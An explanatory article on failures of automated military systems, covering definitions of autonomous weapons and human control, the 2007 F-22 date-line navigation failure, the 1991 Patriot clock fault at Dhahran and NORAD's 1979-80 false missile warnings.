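# Failures of automated military systems, from the F-22s at the International Date Line to autonomous weapons

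## What counts as an automated military system, and what counts as a failure

An automated military system is a machine that carries out a military task by following rules, which either engineers wrote as code or a computer derived from examples. It may run with or without a person watching. Armed forces use such systems to navigate aircraft, track missiles, give early warning of nuclear attack, steer uncrewed boats and, in some weapons, select targets. One such system failed in February 2007, when a flight of US F-22 fighters lost navigation and other computer functions on reaching the International Date Line. The pilots followed their tanker aircraft back to Hawaii, and nobody died and no aircraft crashed. Other failures have killed people, including aircrew shot down by their own side's air defences.

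People often cite cases like these in the debate over weapons that pick their own targets. How relevant each case is depends on what kind of machine failed, whether a person could have stopped it, and what counts as a failure.

### Automated systems and autonomous weapons

Some writers use "automated" only for machines with fixed rules. In *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, defines an automated system as one that follows prescriptive rules without deviation. An autonomous system assesses its surroundings and selects its actions accordingly, usually in pursuit of a set goal. This distinction is hard to apply to real equipment, since an air-defence computer with quite rigid rules also assesses its surroundings. A broad sense of "automated" that covers both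 kinds of system is more useful for studying failures, because a bad fixed rule and a bad learned one can cause the same failure, such as sending a missile to the wrong place.

"Autonomous weapon" is a much narrower term, and two bodies with very different aims nearly agree on its core meaning. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) promotes the laws of war and wants a treaty to restrict these weapons. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) applies the term to weapons that, after a person has activated them, "can select and engage one or more targets without further human intervention". The US military's policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), applies it to a weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version had "human operator".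 Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the Pentagon dropped "human" but defined an operator as a person, so the change seems to make no practical difference. The wording may change again, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive.

The ICRC and the Pentagon agree more on wording than on scope. The ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, because whatever steps on a mine or sails past it sets it off. The Pentagon's directive excludes mines.

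"Select" has a fairly mechanical meaning in both texts. A person switches the weapon on. Its sensors measure heat, shape, speed, sound or radar reflections, and the weapon compares the readings with a stored "target profile", a general description of, say, one type of armoured vehicle. A match triggers the strike. The user knows the profile and the area but, as the ICRC stresses, cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will hit, or exactly when and where. This does not require artificial intelligence. Ships' close-in guns, which shoot down incoming missiles at short range, and the active protection systems that some armoured vehicles carry against rockets can both work this way.

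Four machines show where the boundary runs.

A fighter's flight computers fall well outside the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, because the pilot picks the targets. The computers work out the aircraft's position, help keep it stable and manage its fuel and radios. The F-22s at the date line therefore belong to the history of automated systems in general. They may be a good analogy for autonomous weapons, but anyone who cites them against such weapons needs to explain why the analogy holds.

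A Patriot battery in automatic mode counts as an automated military system. Patriot is a US-made air-defence system that uses a radar, a control computer and launchers to defend an area against aircraft and ballistic missiles. In automatic mode, the computer classifies what the radar detects and launches interceptors at anything it classes as a threat, unless the crew stop it. This closely fits the Department of Defense's category of "operator-supervised autonomous weapon system". The department exempts such systems from an extra round of senior approval when they defend bases or crewed vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle shot by shot. So autonomous weapons already exist and aren't necessarily new, and Patriot batteries have been involved in fatal mistakes.

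Some small attack drones count as autonomous weapons and others do not. Russian and Ukrainian forces now routinely use drones that rely on an operator to choose the target, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. The operator finds a target on the video feed and designates it, and software then steers the drone through the last seconds, even if jamming has cut the radio link. Because a person chose the target, the drone is not an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition, and the Pentagon would call it semi-autonomous.

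By contrast, the drone in that article's headline had no radio link to its operators when it flew into the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. They had sent it towards an area without designating a target, and its software searched for objects of a kind it had been trained to recognise. This makes it autonomous by the Pentagon's definitions. A weapon is still semi-autonomous if its operator selects a "specific target group", such as one particular formation of tanks, instead of a single target. A general class of object, such as a model of tank, does not count as a specific group.

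The Hindustan Times also reports that the operators launched the drones towards a petrol station, and that this one was most likely looking for propane tanks. The software probably still selected the target, since the operators had marked no particular object, but someone could argue that the operators chose the station and left only the aim point to the software. The answer depends on how narrowly one defines the target. The same airframe, camera and computer can be used in both kinds of drone, and investigators could tell which kind they had because they recovered an unencrypted computer module and read its code.

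### Three arrangements of human control

People in the field usually divide control into three types, based on what the human does. A human "in the loop" approves each attack. A human "on the loop" supervises, watching the machine act by itself and able to stop it. In the third type, nobody can step in once the weapon is active.

All three appear in a revision of US targeting doctrine that commanders approved in April 2026 but did not publish. Bloomberg News reviewed it, and NDTV carried the report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes current systems as ones "in which a human initiates actions", anticipates ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.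 If "in the loop" means approving each shot, the remark is hard to reconcile with air defences that can already fire under supervision, unless the official meant only AI-based systems. The phrase is vague, so it helps to ask in each case what the person could do and how long they had to do it.

A person who approves a drone attack by designating its target can still lose control of the drone before it strikes. If jamming cuts the link, that person cannot call the drone back when a school bus pulls up beside the target.

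Supervision has a different weakness, because the operator may not be able to intervene effectively. The Department of Defense expects operators of supervised weapons to be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", including when the weapon has failed. To do so, they have to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, and act in the time available, which in missile defence may be seconds. UNIDIR, drawing on aerospace research, notes that more autonomy can make the operator's job harder, because it sometimes increases the workload and makes it difficult to follow what the system is doing. The ICRC reports that almost all existing autonomous weapons have a person watching in real time who can intervene, but this is reassuring only to the extent that the person can recognise a failure and respond in time.

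The degree of human control can also change while the hardware stays the same. The crew of an air-defence battery can switch it from a mode where they approve each launch to one where they only supervise. A supervised drone that loses its link is no longer supervised. Any account of an accident therefore has to establish which mode the system was in at the time, not just which modes its manual permits.

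### Fault, failure, accident, near miss

A fault is a defect in code, design, data or a physical part. It may go unnoticed for years until something exposes it. A failure is an event in which the system does not do what its users need. Not every failure comes from a fault in some component, and much of the confusion about military accidents arises because people often talk as if it does.

In a hypothetical case, a navy protects a pier with an automatic gun that fires on any craft within two kilometres heading for the pier at more than 40 knots. When the engineers wrote this rule, only attack boats approached that fast. Some years later, the port's ambulance service buys a launch that can do 45 knots, and nobody tells the gun crew. One night the launch races towards the pier with a patient aboard. The radar measures its speed correctly, the computer correctly determines that it is over the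 threshold, and the gun aims accurately and hits the launch. Technicians test the equipment the next morning and find every part working as specified.

The gun still failed badly. Although its rule could fairly be called a design fault, the rule was sound when the engineers wrote it, and the harbour changed afterwards. An investigator who looked for a broken part, or for code that departed from the specification, would find nothing and might report that the system had worked.

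The Department of Defense defines failure broadly enough to include this case. The definition covers any actual or perceived loss of intended function and any inability to perform "as intended or designed". The pier gun performed as designed but not as intended. The possible causes listed in the definition include coding errors, malfunctions, human error, jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". UNIDIR, which borrowed the 2012 version of the definition, added that a failed system may keep functioning, but in a very altered way.

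Suppose the same gun's code misreads the speed of boats approaching from the north, where a breakwater blocks all traffic. This is a fault without a failure, though it could cause one if the breakwater were removed. If an attack boat approaches at 38 knots and the gun doesn't fire, that is also a failure. Because weapons can fail by not firing, the Pentagon adds that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still doing the job, rather than never engaging targets.

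An accident is a failure that causes unintended harm. This definition is harder to apply to weapons, because they are meant to cause harm. UNIDIR therefore counts an event as an accident if a weapon harms people its users did not intend to harm, or causes harm at a time or place they did not intend. Armed forces generally use the word more broadly and include the loss of an aircraft whose crew survive.

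A near miss is a failure that someone or something catches before it does harm. If a sailor at the pier recognises the ambulance launch and presses the stop button, the gun has failed in the same way, but the patient lives. Near misses are awkward evidence because one person can cite the episode to show that the machine was dangerous and another to show that the safeguards worked, and both are partly right.

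### Telling friend from foe, and how far to rely on the machine

Air defences can mistake a friendly or civilian aircraft for an enemy when it does not identify itself correctly. They use IFF (identification friend or foe) to avoid shooting at their own side. A radar site or aircraft sends a coded radio challenge, and equipment on a friendly aircraft answers with a coded reply. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy. Its equipment may have broken down, its crew may have set the wrong code, or it may be a civilian aircraft that does not carry the military codes.

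Fratricide, or "friendly fire", is a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces. The Pentagon's term "unintended engagement" is broader, and also covers civilians and anyone else the commander did not mean to attack.

A crew watching an automatic system needs to know when to let it run and when to doubt it. Calibrated trust is reliance that matches how reliable the system is in the current conditions. Trust here refers to what people do, such as how often they check or override the system's output, rather than how they feel about it. A crew that trusts a poor system too much to question it will let it fire on friendly forces, and a crew that trusts a good one too little and switches it off may let a real missile through.

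"In the conditions at hand" is the hard part of the definition. A hypothetical system might classify 99 tracks in 100 correctly on a test range but only 80 in 100 under jamming. A crew whose trust in it was well calibrated on the range would rely on it far too much in battle. The ICRC argues that the same weapon is inherently less reliable in combat than in peacetime, because it faces much more hacking, deception and unforeseen interaction with enemy weapons.

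Judging whether a system deserved trust requires a record of how it behaved, and the public record is very uneven. After a fatal crash or the loss of an expensive aircraft, armed forces commonly order an investigation with access to wreckage, recordings and witnesses, and some of the reports are published in full. When everyone returns safely, the only public record of a failure may be a press statement. Failures in combat are harder to document because the evidence may burn or end up with the enemy, and Anews notes that public information does not always establish how far a person was involved in a given attack. Much of the development work is also secret. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a review of military AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*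 (2026) called the review a rare look inside. The auditors had surveyed ten officials about ten of more than 300 projects.

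## The F-22s at the International Date Line, February 2007

The public record of the F-22 failure consists only of a few short Air Force statements, press reports that repeat or embellish them, a television interview, and a detailed message of uncertain origin that people copied onto internet forums. These sources show fairly clearly what happened, but much less clearly why.

### The flight

In February 2007 the US Air Force sent the F-22A Raptor, its new stealth fighter, overseas for the first time. Twelve jets of the 27th Fighter Squadron were flying from Langley Air Force Base in Virginia to Kadena Air Base in Okinawa, Japan, with a stop at Hickam Air Force Base in Hawaii. The leg from Hickam to Kadena takes about 12 hours, so tankers flew with the fighters to refuel them.

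A group of the fighters left Hickam on 10 February. Air Force officials told Time magazine that the jets began to have trouble with GPS and communications links about a third of the way into the flight. In the Air Force's fullest account to reporters, published in The Honolulu Advertiser's *Raptor glitches being fixed* (2007), a "navigation anomaly" disabled several computer systems on six jets as they crossed the International Date Line. Several pilots tried unsuccessfully to reboot the systems. One contacted Lockheed Martin, the aircraft's main builder, to troubleshoot in flight, but that didn't help either, and the jets returned to Hawaii with the tankers.

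A message dated 12 February 2007, which looks like an internal Air Force report to a commander, gives a far more detailed version. DingerX (2007) posted the text on the technology site Slashdot in *F-22 Navigation Glitch* and described it as "purportedly unclassified". The Air Force does not seem to have confirmed or denied that the message is real.

According to this message, about four hours into the flight, six jets suffered a "significant avionics failure" (avionics are an aircraft's electronic systems). Both navigation units failed in all six jets. The pilots lost every indication of heading and attitude (the aircraft's tilt relative to the horizon). They also lost their radio navigation aids and the flight path marker, a display symbol that shows where the aircraft is actually going. The radar failed, and the flight-control and fuel systems degraded. The pilots still had airspeed, altitude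 and a backup radio, and the engines, electrical power and aerial refuelling worked normally.

The flight lead, Lt. Col. Wade Tolliver, set up a call with Lockheed Martin through the tanker. The engineers suggested restarting the avionics and resetting the date and time, but nothing worked. Tolliver considered continuing to Japan but decided against it. He also recalled two more F-22s that were about an hour behind him and had not yet reached the date line. The six pilots tried more restarts after crossing back over the line, again without success. The faults cleared only after the pilots landed, shut the jets down completely and restarted the engines.

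According to the message, engineers had reproduced the problem in two F-22 laboratories by 12 February. Northrop Grumman, which makes the navigation units, had written a fix, and one of the laboratories was testing it. The new software then had to be loaded onto each jet, but the squadron's loading equipment had already gone ahead to Japan. FlightGlobal reported that Lockheed Martin was rushing the fix to Hawaii.

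The first two jets reached Kadena on 16 February, according to *First F-22 Raptors arrive at Kadena* (2007). Johnson, writing for the base's public affairs office, reported in *Raptors arrive at Kadena* (2007) that the other ten landed that weekend. All twelve left for home on 10 May, according to Johnson's *Deployed F-22s leave Pac, back to Langley* (2007). The Air Force therefore lost no aircraft at the date line or in the three months that followed.

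### Checking the accounts against one another

Reports of the number of aircraft range from four to 12, the size of the whole deployment. The Air Force's first statement, reproduced in DefenceTalk's *F-22A Deployment to Kadena Delayed* (2007), mentioned a deployment of 12 jets and the safe return of "all aircraft", but did not give the number that had taken off that day. FlightGlobal and iTnews' *Stealth fighters hit by software crash* both reported that 12 turned back. In Computerwoche's *US Air Force cancels mission after software glitch*, an Air Force spokesman said that 12 jets were on the way and six of them malfunctioned.

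The figure of eight jets comes from CNN. In the transcript in *That Deaf, Dumb, and Blind Jet* (2007), the anchor John Roberts mentions six jets and, a few sentences later, eight. In the message, six jets failed and two followed, which would explain both numbers. Aviation Week's *F-22 problems prompt Pentagon review* described "four lead ships" crossing the line, which doesn't fit the other accounts unless it means the front part of the group. Six is the best-supported number of failures, because two separate Air Force briefings gave it.

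The release from Hickam gave the date as 10 February and the one from Kadena gave 11 February, but both probably refer to the same moment. Japan is 19 hours ahead of Hawaii, so when it is 5 a.m. or later in Hawaii, it is already the next day at Kadena.

The best-known description of the failure comes from Don Shepperd, a retired Air Force major general, in a CNN interview that Defense Industry Daily's *F-22 Squadron Shot Down by the International Date Line* dates to 24 February. Shepperd said "All systems dumped" and insisted that he meant all of them. This cannot be literally true, because he went on to list navigation, fuel and only "part of" the communications. He also explained that an F-22's controls run through computers instead of cables, so the jets could hardly have flown for hours back to Hawaii with every computer down. Shepperd was not on the flight and did not say who had told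 him about it. The story then grew as people repeated it. *Software Bug Halts F-22 Flight*, mgh02114's Slashdot summary of the CNN report, described twelve fighters with all their on-board computers crashed.

Only StrategyPage (2007), a military news site, reported that some pilots fixed the problem by rebooting and that the rest followed other aircraft home. It named no source, and the Air Force's account contradicts its report. The writer may have heard that restarts eventually worked, but not that this happened on the ground.

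Shepperd and Time both put the repair at 48 hours, which fits a message that describes a finished but untested fix two days after the flight. The jets were not necessarily ready to fly by then. *Software issues force Raptors to turn back* (Cole, 2007) reported on 14 February that engineers were still working on the update. Writing the fix seems to have taken about two days, and testing and installing it took most of the week.

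None of the pilots on the flight seems to have described the failure in public. Johnson's release from Kadena includes comments from Tolliver, but they are about the deployment. The Air Force's briefings are official but second-hand, and Tom Bergeson, the colonel The Honolulu Advertiser quoted by name, was speaking from Virginia.

If the message is genuine, it is the closest thing to a first-hand record. A second, shorter copy appeared in *Why we have backups* (2007), on a forum for people who build their own aircraft, where the poster wrote that it had crossed his desk and was real. This copy does not corroborate the first, because both come from the same text. A better reason to take the message seriously is that it matches the Air Force's account on the number of jets, the failed restarts and the call to Lockheed Martin, but it remains unverified.

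### What the Air Force and Lockheed Martin said about the cause

The Air Force's public statements were never much more specific than "a software issue" affecting navigation. When FlightGlobal asked about rumours that the date line was to blame, the Air Force declined to discuss "specific aircraft systems or locations", citing operational security. Lockheed Martin disputed the rumours. Company officials called the timing coincidental, according to an Orlando Sentinel article by Richard Burnett and Chris Cobbs that survives in the blog post *Perhaps They Should Have Tested More* (2007). In April, Government Executive's *Raptor's Roost* (2007) reported that neither the Air Force nor the company had explained the failure. No official account of the cause seems to have appeared since. *Raptors Deploy* (Hehs, 2007), an article in Lockheed Martin's magazine, described the deployment without mentioning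 the failure.

Lockheed Martin's denial is hard to assess. Six jets that fail together must share a cause, but it need not be the date line. All six had been flying for about four hours, so a software timer that overflowed after four hours would have disabled them at roughly the same place. One reason to doubt this explanation is that the two jets an hour behind must have flown for around six hours, out and back, and the message mentions no failure in either.

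The geography also points to the date line, which follows the 180° meridian in that part of the Pacific. The direct route from Hickam to Kadena is 7,500 km long and crosses the meridian after about 2,300 km, a little under a third of the way, so a jet on a 12-hour flight would get there in just under four hours.

The calendar date and the sign of the longitude both change at the date line. Time and StrategyPage blamed the date, while iTnews wrote that the problem "seems" to have come from the change in longitude. The date is the weaker explanation, because GPS time is a continuous count that is the same everywhere on Earth, so an aircraft doesn't need to adjust it when crossing the line. Resetting the date and time also did not help the pilots, if the message is right. According to the message, the fault was in the navigation units' software "when the aircraft transitions between East/West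 Longitude".

### The longitude conjecture

The usual explanation is a longitude error, but this is conjecture because nobody has published the faulty code. The following example only shows how such an error could arise.

Navigation software often stores longitude as a number between -180° and 180°, with west negative and east positive. Suppose a jet flying west at 25°N passes from 179.99°W to 179.99°E. It has moved 0.02°, or about 2 km at that latitude. A program that finds the movement by subtracting the old longitude from the new one gets

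179.99° - (-179.99°) = 359.98°

which is about 36,000 km, almost a full circuit of the globe. The direction is wrong too, because a positive result means east. The jet needs roughly 12 seconds to fly 2 km, so the implied speed is around 3,000 km per second.

The standard correction wraps the difference into the range from -180° to 180°:

movement = ((new - old + 180°) mod 360°) - 180°

Here "mod 360°" means the non-negative remainder after division by 360°. In the example, 359.98° + 180° = 539.98°. The remainder is 179.98°, and subtracting 180° leaves -0.02°, which correctly means 0.02° west. Away from the line, the formula makes no difference. For a jet that flies from 158.00°W to 158.02°W, the result is -0.02° with or without it.

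This correction can still fail in several common programming languages, where the remainder of a negative number is negative. When the jet crosses eastwards on the way home, plain subtraction gives -359.98°, and adding 180° gives -179.98°. The remainder after dividing by 360° should be 180.02°, and subtracting 180° then gives the correct movement of 0.02° east. In those languages, however, the program would keep -179.98°, subtract 180° and return to -359.98°, an error that tests of westward crossings alone would not reveal.

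A wrong longitude alone would not remove a pilot's artificial horizon, so the conjecture needs a further step. The F-22's navigation unit supplies attitude, heading and velocity as well as position, according to Northrop Grumman (2004). A unit of this type starts from a known position and tracks movement with gyroscopes and accelerometers. Small errors build up, so the software continually checks the result against GPS and corrects it. If a subtraction across the line makes the two position estimates appear 36,000 km apart, the software might treat the difference as a sensor failure and take the whole unit offline. The pilot would then lose correct attitude and heading data along with the wrong position.

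Other systems that depend on the unit would be affected next. A radar needs the aircraft's tilt and velocity to point its beam and interpret the returning signal. Flight-control software may fall back on simpler rules when it loses the same data. Fuel gauges may also need the tilt, because fuel runs to one end of a tank when the aircraft climbs or banks. The resulting failures would closely resemble those listed in the message, although no public document confirms these particular links for the F-22.

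A subtraction error at the moment of crossing is at best an incomplete explanation, because restarting the units a few minutes later should have fixed the problem, and it did not. The bad value may have stayed in a part of the memory that only a full shutdown cleared. Or the units may have been unable to realign themselves in the air, since inertial systems find level and north most easily when the aircraft is standing still.

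### Common-mode failure

Two navigation units in each jet and six jets in the group look like plenty of insurance, but spares only help in this way if they fail independently. Suppose that each jet has a probability p of losing navigation on a given flight, and that one jet's failure has no bearing on another's. The probability that all six fail is then

p × p × p × p × p × p = p⁶

If p is 1 in 100, this is one in a trillion.

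Identical software breaks the assumption of independence. If all six jets run the same faulty code and receive the same input, whatever disables one will disable the others, so the probability that all six fail is close to p, or 1 in 100. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. The same reasoning applies inside each jet. Two independent units would both fail with probability p², but two copies of the same program given the same longitude would both fail with a probability close to p.

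Computers running the same code on the same input normally do the same thing every time, so it makes most sense to read p as the probability, before anyone has flown the route, that the software contains a fault that the route will expose. If the fault exists, sending more jets does not help.

Even if only a small proportion of failures have a shared cause, p⁶ is far too low. If p is still 1 in 100 but a tenth of failures come from a shared cause, all six jets would fail together about once in a thousand flights, which is a billion times the rate given by p⁶.

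The pilots got home with equipment that did not share the fault. They had their airspeed and altitude readings, a backup radio, and the tankers, which crossed the same stretch of ocean with different navigation systems and could still find Hawaii. *Why we have backups* concludes that a backup should be dissimilar to the system it replaces. That is sound advice, but expensive, because it means paying for a second design as well as a second unit.

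The Air Force itself reported that six jets lost their navigation systems on one flight, and it then patched all 87 of its F-22s. The point about shared software therefore does not depend on the leaked message or the longitude theory. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) worries that a flaw copied across identical autonomous weapons could likewise make many of them fail at once.

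### A minor issue or a lucky escape

Lt. Gen. Loyd Utterback, who commanded the 13th Air Force in Hawaii, called the failure "a minor issue". There is a decent case for this view. The failure happened in peacetime, on a delivery flight, beside tankers that the route required. Engineers found the problem within hours and had a fix in about two days, and all twelve jets completed the deployment. New aircraft have faults, and a long first trip is a good time to find them. "There is no substitute for flying something," Bergeson told reporters, according to a wire report posted on an aviation forum by Midnight Mike (2007).

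Thomas Christie, who ran the Pentagon's operational testing from 2001 to 2005, agreed that it was a good thing the fault came to light when it did. He told Government Executive that the results could have been disastrous during a military operation or in bad weather. Shepperd said on CNN that the pilots could probably have found the Hawaiian Islands on their own, but that landing in bad weather without an attitude reference could have gone very badly.

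These views conflict less than they seem to. "Minor" is a fair description of the outcome and may well be fair for the code change, but it is a poor description of six fighters losing attitude, heading and navigation over the middle of the Pacific. The incident was a near miss because, although the tankers were part of the plan, the good weather was at least partly luck.

The incident is very limited evidence about autonomous weapons, because a pilot was flying each jet and no weapon misfired. The pilots also knew at once that their instruments had failed, and they stopped relying on them. A weapon that attacks the wrong target, like the pier gun, may give its operator no such warning. Since no error of that kind occurred with the F-22s, the incident cannot show how often one would happen or whether a supervisor would catch it. It also cannot give a failure rate for the F-22's own software,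 which would require a count of the comparable flights that went well.

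## Investigations that looked for a technical fault: Patriot at Dhahran, false missile warnings and an F-35 in Alaska

The code that disabled the F-22s has never become public, so the exact fault is still conjecture. Government auditors did obtain and check the code behind an earlier and far deadlier failure, that of the Patriot missile defence system in the Gulf War. On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile hit a US Army barracks near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 Americans. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* put the number of wounded at 97 and reported that no Patriots were fired at the missile.

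### The Patriot battery at Dhahran, 1991

GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to the way the battery's computer handled time. (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, then called the General Accounting Office.)

Engineers had designed Patriot for a war in Europe, to shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 mph. It was meant to run for only a few hours in one place so that the enemy could not find it. In Saudi Arabia and Israel, crews generally kept the batteries in permanent positions and, for the first time, used them against Scuds, which fly at about 3,750 mph.

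To track a missile, the radar first searches its whole beam. When it detects an object that looks like a Scud, the computer predicts where a Scud would be at the next look and places a window, called a range gate, around that point. The radar then processes only what appears inside the window. If the object appears there, the computer treats it as a confirmed Scud and the battery can fire. If the window is in the wrong place, the battery loses track of the missile.

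The prediction depends on the missile's speed and the time since the last detection. The battery's clock counted time as a whole number of tenths of a second, and the fault was in the software's conversion of this count into seconds.

### A tenth of a second in 24 bits

Binary notation cannot express one tenth exactly, just as decimal notation cannot express one third exactly. In binary,

0.1 = 0.000110011001100110011...

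and the pattern 0011 repeats forever. The computer's registers, the small stores in which it does arithmetic, held only 24 bits, so it had to cut the number short. GAO does not write out the calculation, but its figures follow if one bit holds the sign and the other 23 hold the fraction. Then

0.1 × 2²³ = 838,860.8

and the computer drops the final 0.8. The value it stores is 838,860 / 2²³, or about 0.0999999046. Each tick of the clock therefore comes out too short by

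0.8 / 2²³ ≈ 0.0000000954 seconds.

This is tiny, but there are 36,000 ticks in an hour, so the computer falls behind by about 0.0034 seconds per hour. The distance by which the window is misplaced is roughly this error multiplied by the missile's speed. GAO gives the following results:

| Hours of continuous running | Ticks | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the window (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
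| 8 | 288,000 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 720,000 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 3,600,000 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The distances imply a Scud speed of about 2,000 metres per second. The speed in GAO's text, 3,750 mph, is about 1,680 metres per second, which would give a shift of roughly 575 metres after 100 hours. The difference does not affect the conclusion.

Israeli crews had measured a 20% shift after eight hours. If 55 metres is 20% of the window, the window is about 275 metres long. Army officials told GAO that Patriot cannot track a Scud once the shift reaches 50%, because the target is then at the edge of the window. At 2.5% per hour, this takes 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, so its window had shifted by about two and a half times its own length.

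A slow clock should not by itself spoil the prediction. If two successive readings are both a third of a second behind, the interval between them is still almost exactly right. The software must therefore have compared times with different errors. Robert Skeel, a numerical analyst, argued in SIAM News in 1992 that programmers had added a more accurate time conversion to some parts of the program but not others, so the errors no longer cancelled out.

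### A known fault and a late patch

The Army knew about the problem two weeks before the attack. The Israelis had attached data recorders to their Patriots, and the Patriot Project Office in Alabama received the measurements on 11 February. US commanders had portable recorders too, but decided not to use them because they feared the recorders might shut the system down.

Officials at the project office thought the Israeli experience was unusual because they assumed other crews did not run their batteries for eight hours or more at a time. They still confirmed the loss of accuracy, corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. They did not use the Israeli data to calculate when a battery would stop tracking Scuds altogether, although this would have taken only one line of arithmetic.

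On 21 February the office warned Patriot users that "very long run times" could shift the window and that a software change was coming, but it did not say how long was too long. According to GAO, officials presumed that no crew would run a battery long enough for it to lose its targets, so they saw no need for more detail. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the Scud hit the barracks. Army officials blamed the delay on the difficulty of arranging transport in wartime.

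The crew could have removed the error without the patch by restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. A restart every few hours would have kept the window close to its target. A message that set a limit of, say, eight hours between restarts might have saved the people in the barracks. Without that message, a supervisor at the console could not easily have caught the error, because the system was searching an empty part of the sky and showed no sign of a fault.

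GAO had strong evidence for the fault. Its staff interviewed the people who maintained the software and read the Army's analysis. They examined the programs for surveillance, tracking and engagement, including the machine instructions that caused the error, and took part in a simulation at the Army's test facility. The minutes before the impact are less certain, because Patriot had no built-in recorder and the Americans had left the portable ones unused. GAO therefore had to infer where the window was from the running time. The report also cannot show that the 28 would have lived if the software had been correct, because a battery that tracks a missile may still miss it.

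The fault had been harmless as long as crews used Patriot as its designers expected. It kept the battery from firing, whereas the errors in 2003 led Patriots to shoot down friendly aircraft.

### NORAD's false warnings, 1979 and 1980

Early-warning computers have failed in a different way, by reporting missiles that did not exist. The best-documented cases come from NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for an attack on North America.

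US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) examined the missile warning system's false alarms for the Senate Armed Services Committee. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* describes a network with two kinds of sensor. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor soon after launch, and ground radars detect the missile itself some minutes later. The two rely on different physical effects, so something that causes a false reading in one is unlikely to cause one in the other. NORAD's computers in Colorado analyse the data and send the results to three other command posts, including those of the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine can take much less.

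False indications were routine. In 1979, officers held 78 conferences about detections that might have meant a threat to North America, and another 1,544 about other events, such as natural heat sources or changes to the sensors. If the NORAD commander thought a threat was possible, a second type of conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. This happened four times in 1979 and the first half of 1980. One of these conferences was held after a radar picked up a falling rocket body, and another after the Soviet Union launched four missiles in a training exercise. The other two followed false alarms from NORAD's own computers. A third type of conference would have included the president, but nobody had ever called one.

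The first of the two computer alarms came on 9 November 1979, when data from a simulated attack got into the live warning system and appeared as a mass Soviet raid. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, missile crews went on the highest alert, bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president. Six minutes later, satellite data had not confirmed any missiles, and leaders decided against retaliation. The satellite data could expose the error because the false data had entered the computers downstream of the satellites.

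GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) blames the practice of using the live system to test software. NORAD then acquired a separate test site for $16 million. Both official reports agree that the data came from a test, but they say only that it entered "inadvertently", not whether an operator's mistake or the software let it through.

The 1980 alarm is much better documented. At about 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading towards the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC's officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch, but the SAC duty controller still ordered crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display then cleared. After a while it showed intercontinental missiles instead, and then the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles.

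Hart and Goldwater list three observations that convinced officers within minutes that the data were false. The sensors had detected nothing. The displays did not follow any pattern that a real attack would produce. And the command posts were receiving different numbers, although a real attack should have looked the same at all of them. Officers could make the first observation partly because the satellites and one type of radar sent their data straight to all four command posts as well as through NORAD. SAC and the Pentagon could therefore compare NORAD's message with a source that did not depend on NORAD's computers.

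Engineers ran the system in the same configuration to try to reproduce the error. On 6 June they succeeded, and SAC's crews started their engines again. The White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that afternoon, calls the information "almost identical" to that of 3 June but notes that officers contained the second alarm before it led to a threat assessment conference. GAO's list of such conferences includes 6 June, probably by mistake, since the senators' list agrees with the memo.

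The cause was a faulty chip in a device that put NORAD's results into messages for the other command posts. In testimony in 1985, GAO priced the chip at 46 cents. Its failure led to an alarm largely because of how the messages were designed. NORAD constantly sent filler messages to check that its lines were working. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. The chip replaced some zeros at random with the digit 2, which made the line checks look like reports of an attack. No software compared the outgoing message with the data that had gone into it, and NORAD's officers had no display that showed what they were sending.

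NORAD fixed all three weaknesses by changing the filler to a format that contained no missile numbers, adding error checks and installing a display of outgoing messages. SAC had required its duty officer to alert the bomber force at any indication of attack. It changed this procedure so that, under most conditions, the officer first had to compare NORAD's data with the direct feed from the sensors.

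The finding that the chip failed is solid because engineers reproduced the failure and several outside laboratories examined the part. They found tarnish on its pins but concluded that it had not caused the failure, so the investigation did not explain why the chip failed.

### How close the alarms came to war

Official judgements of the danger differ. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States was "in no way" close to unleashing nuclear war in June 1980. They thought the whole system had worked, because people had correctly judged the machine's errors. GAO reported in 1981 that the false warnings "nearly caused an international crisis", and testified four years later that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

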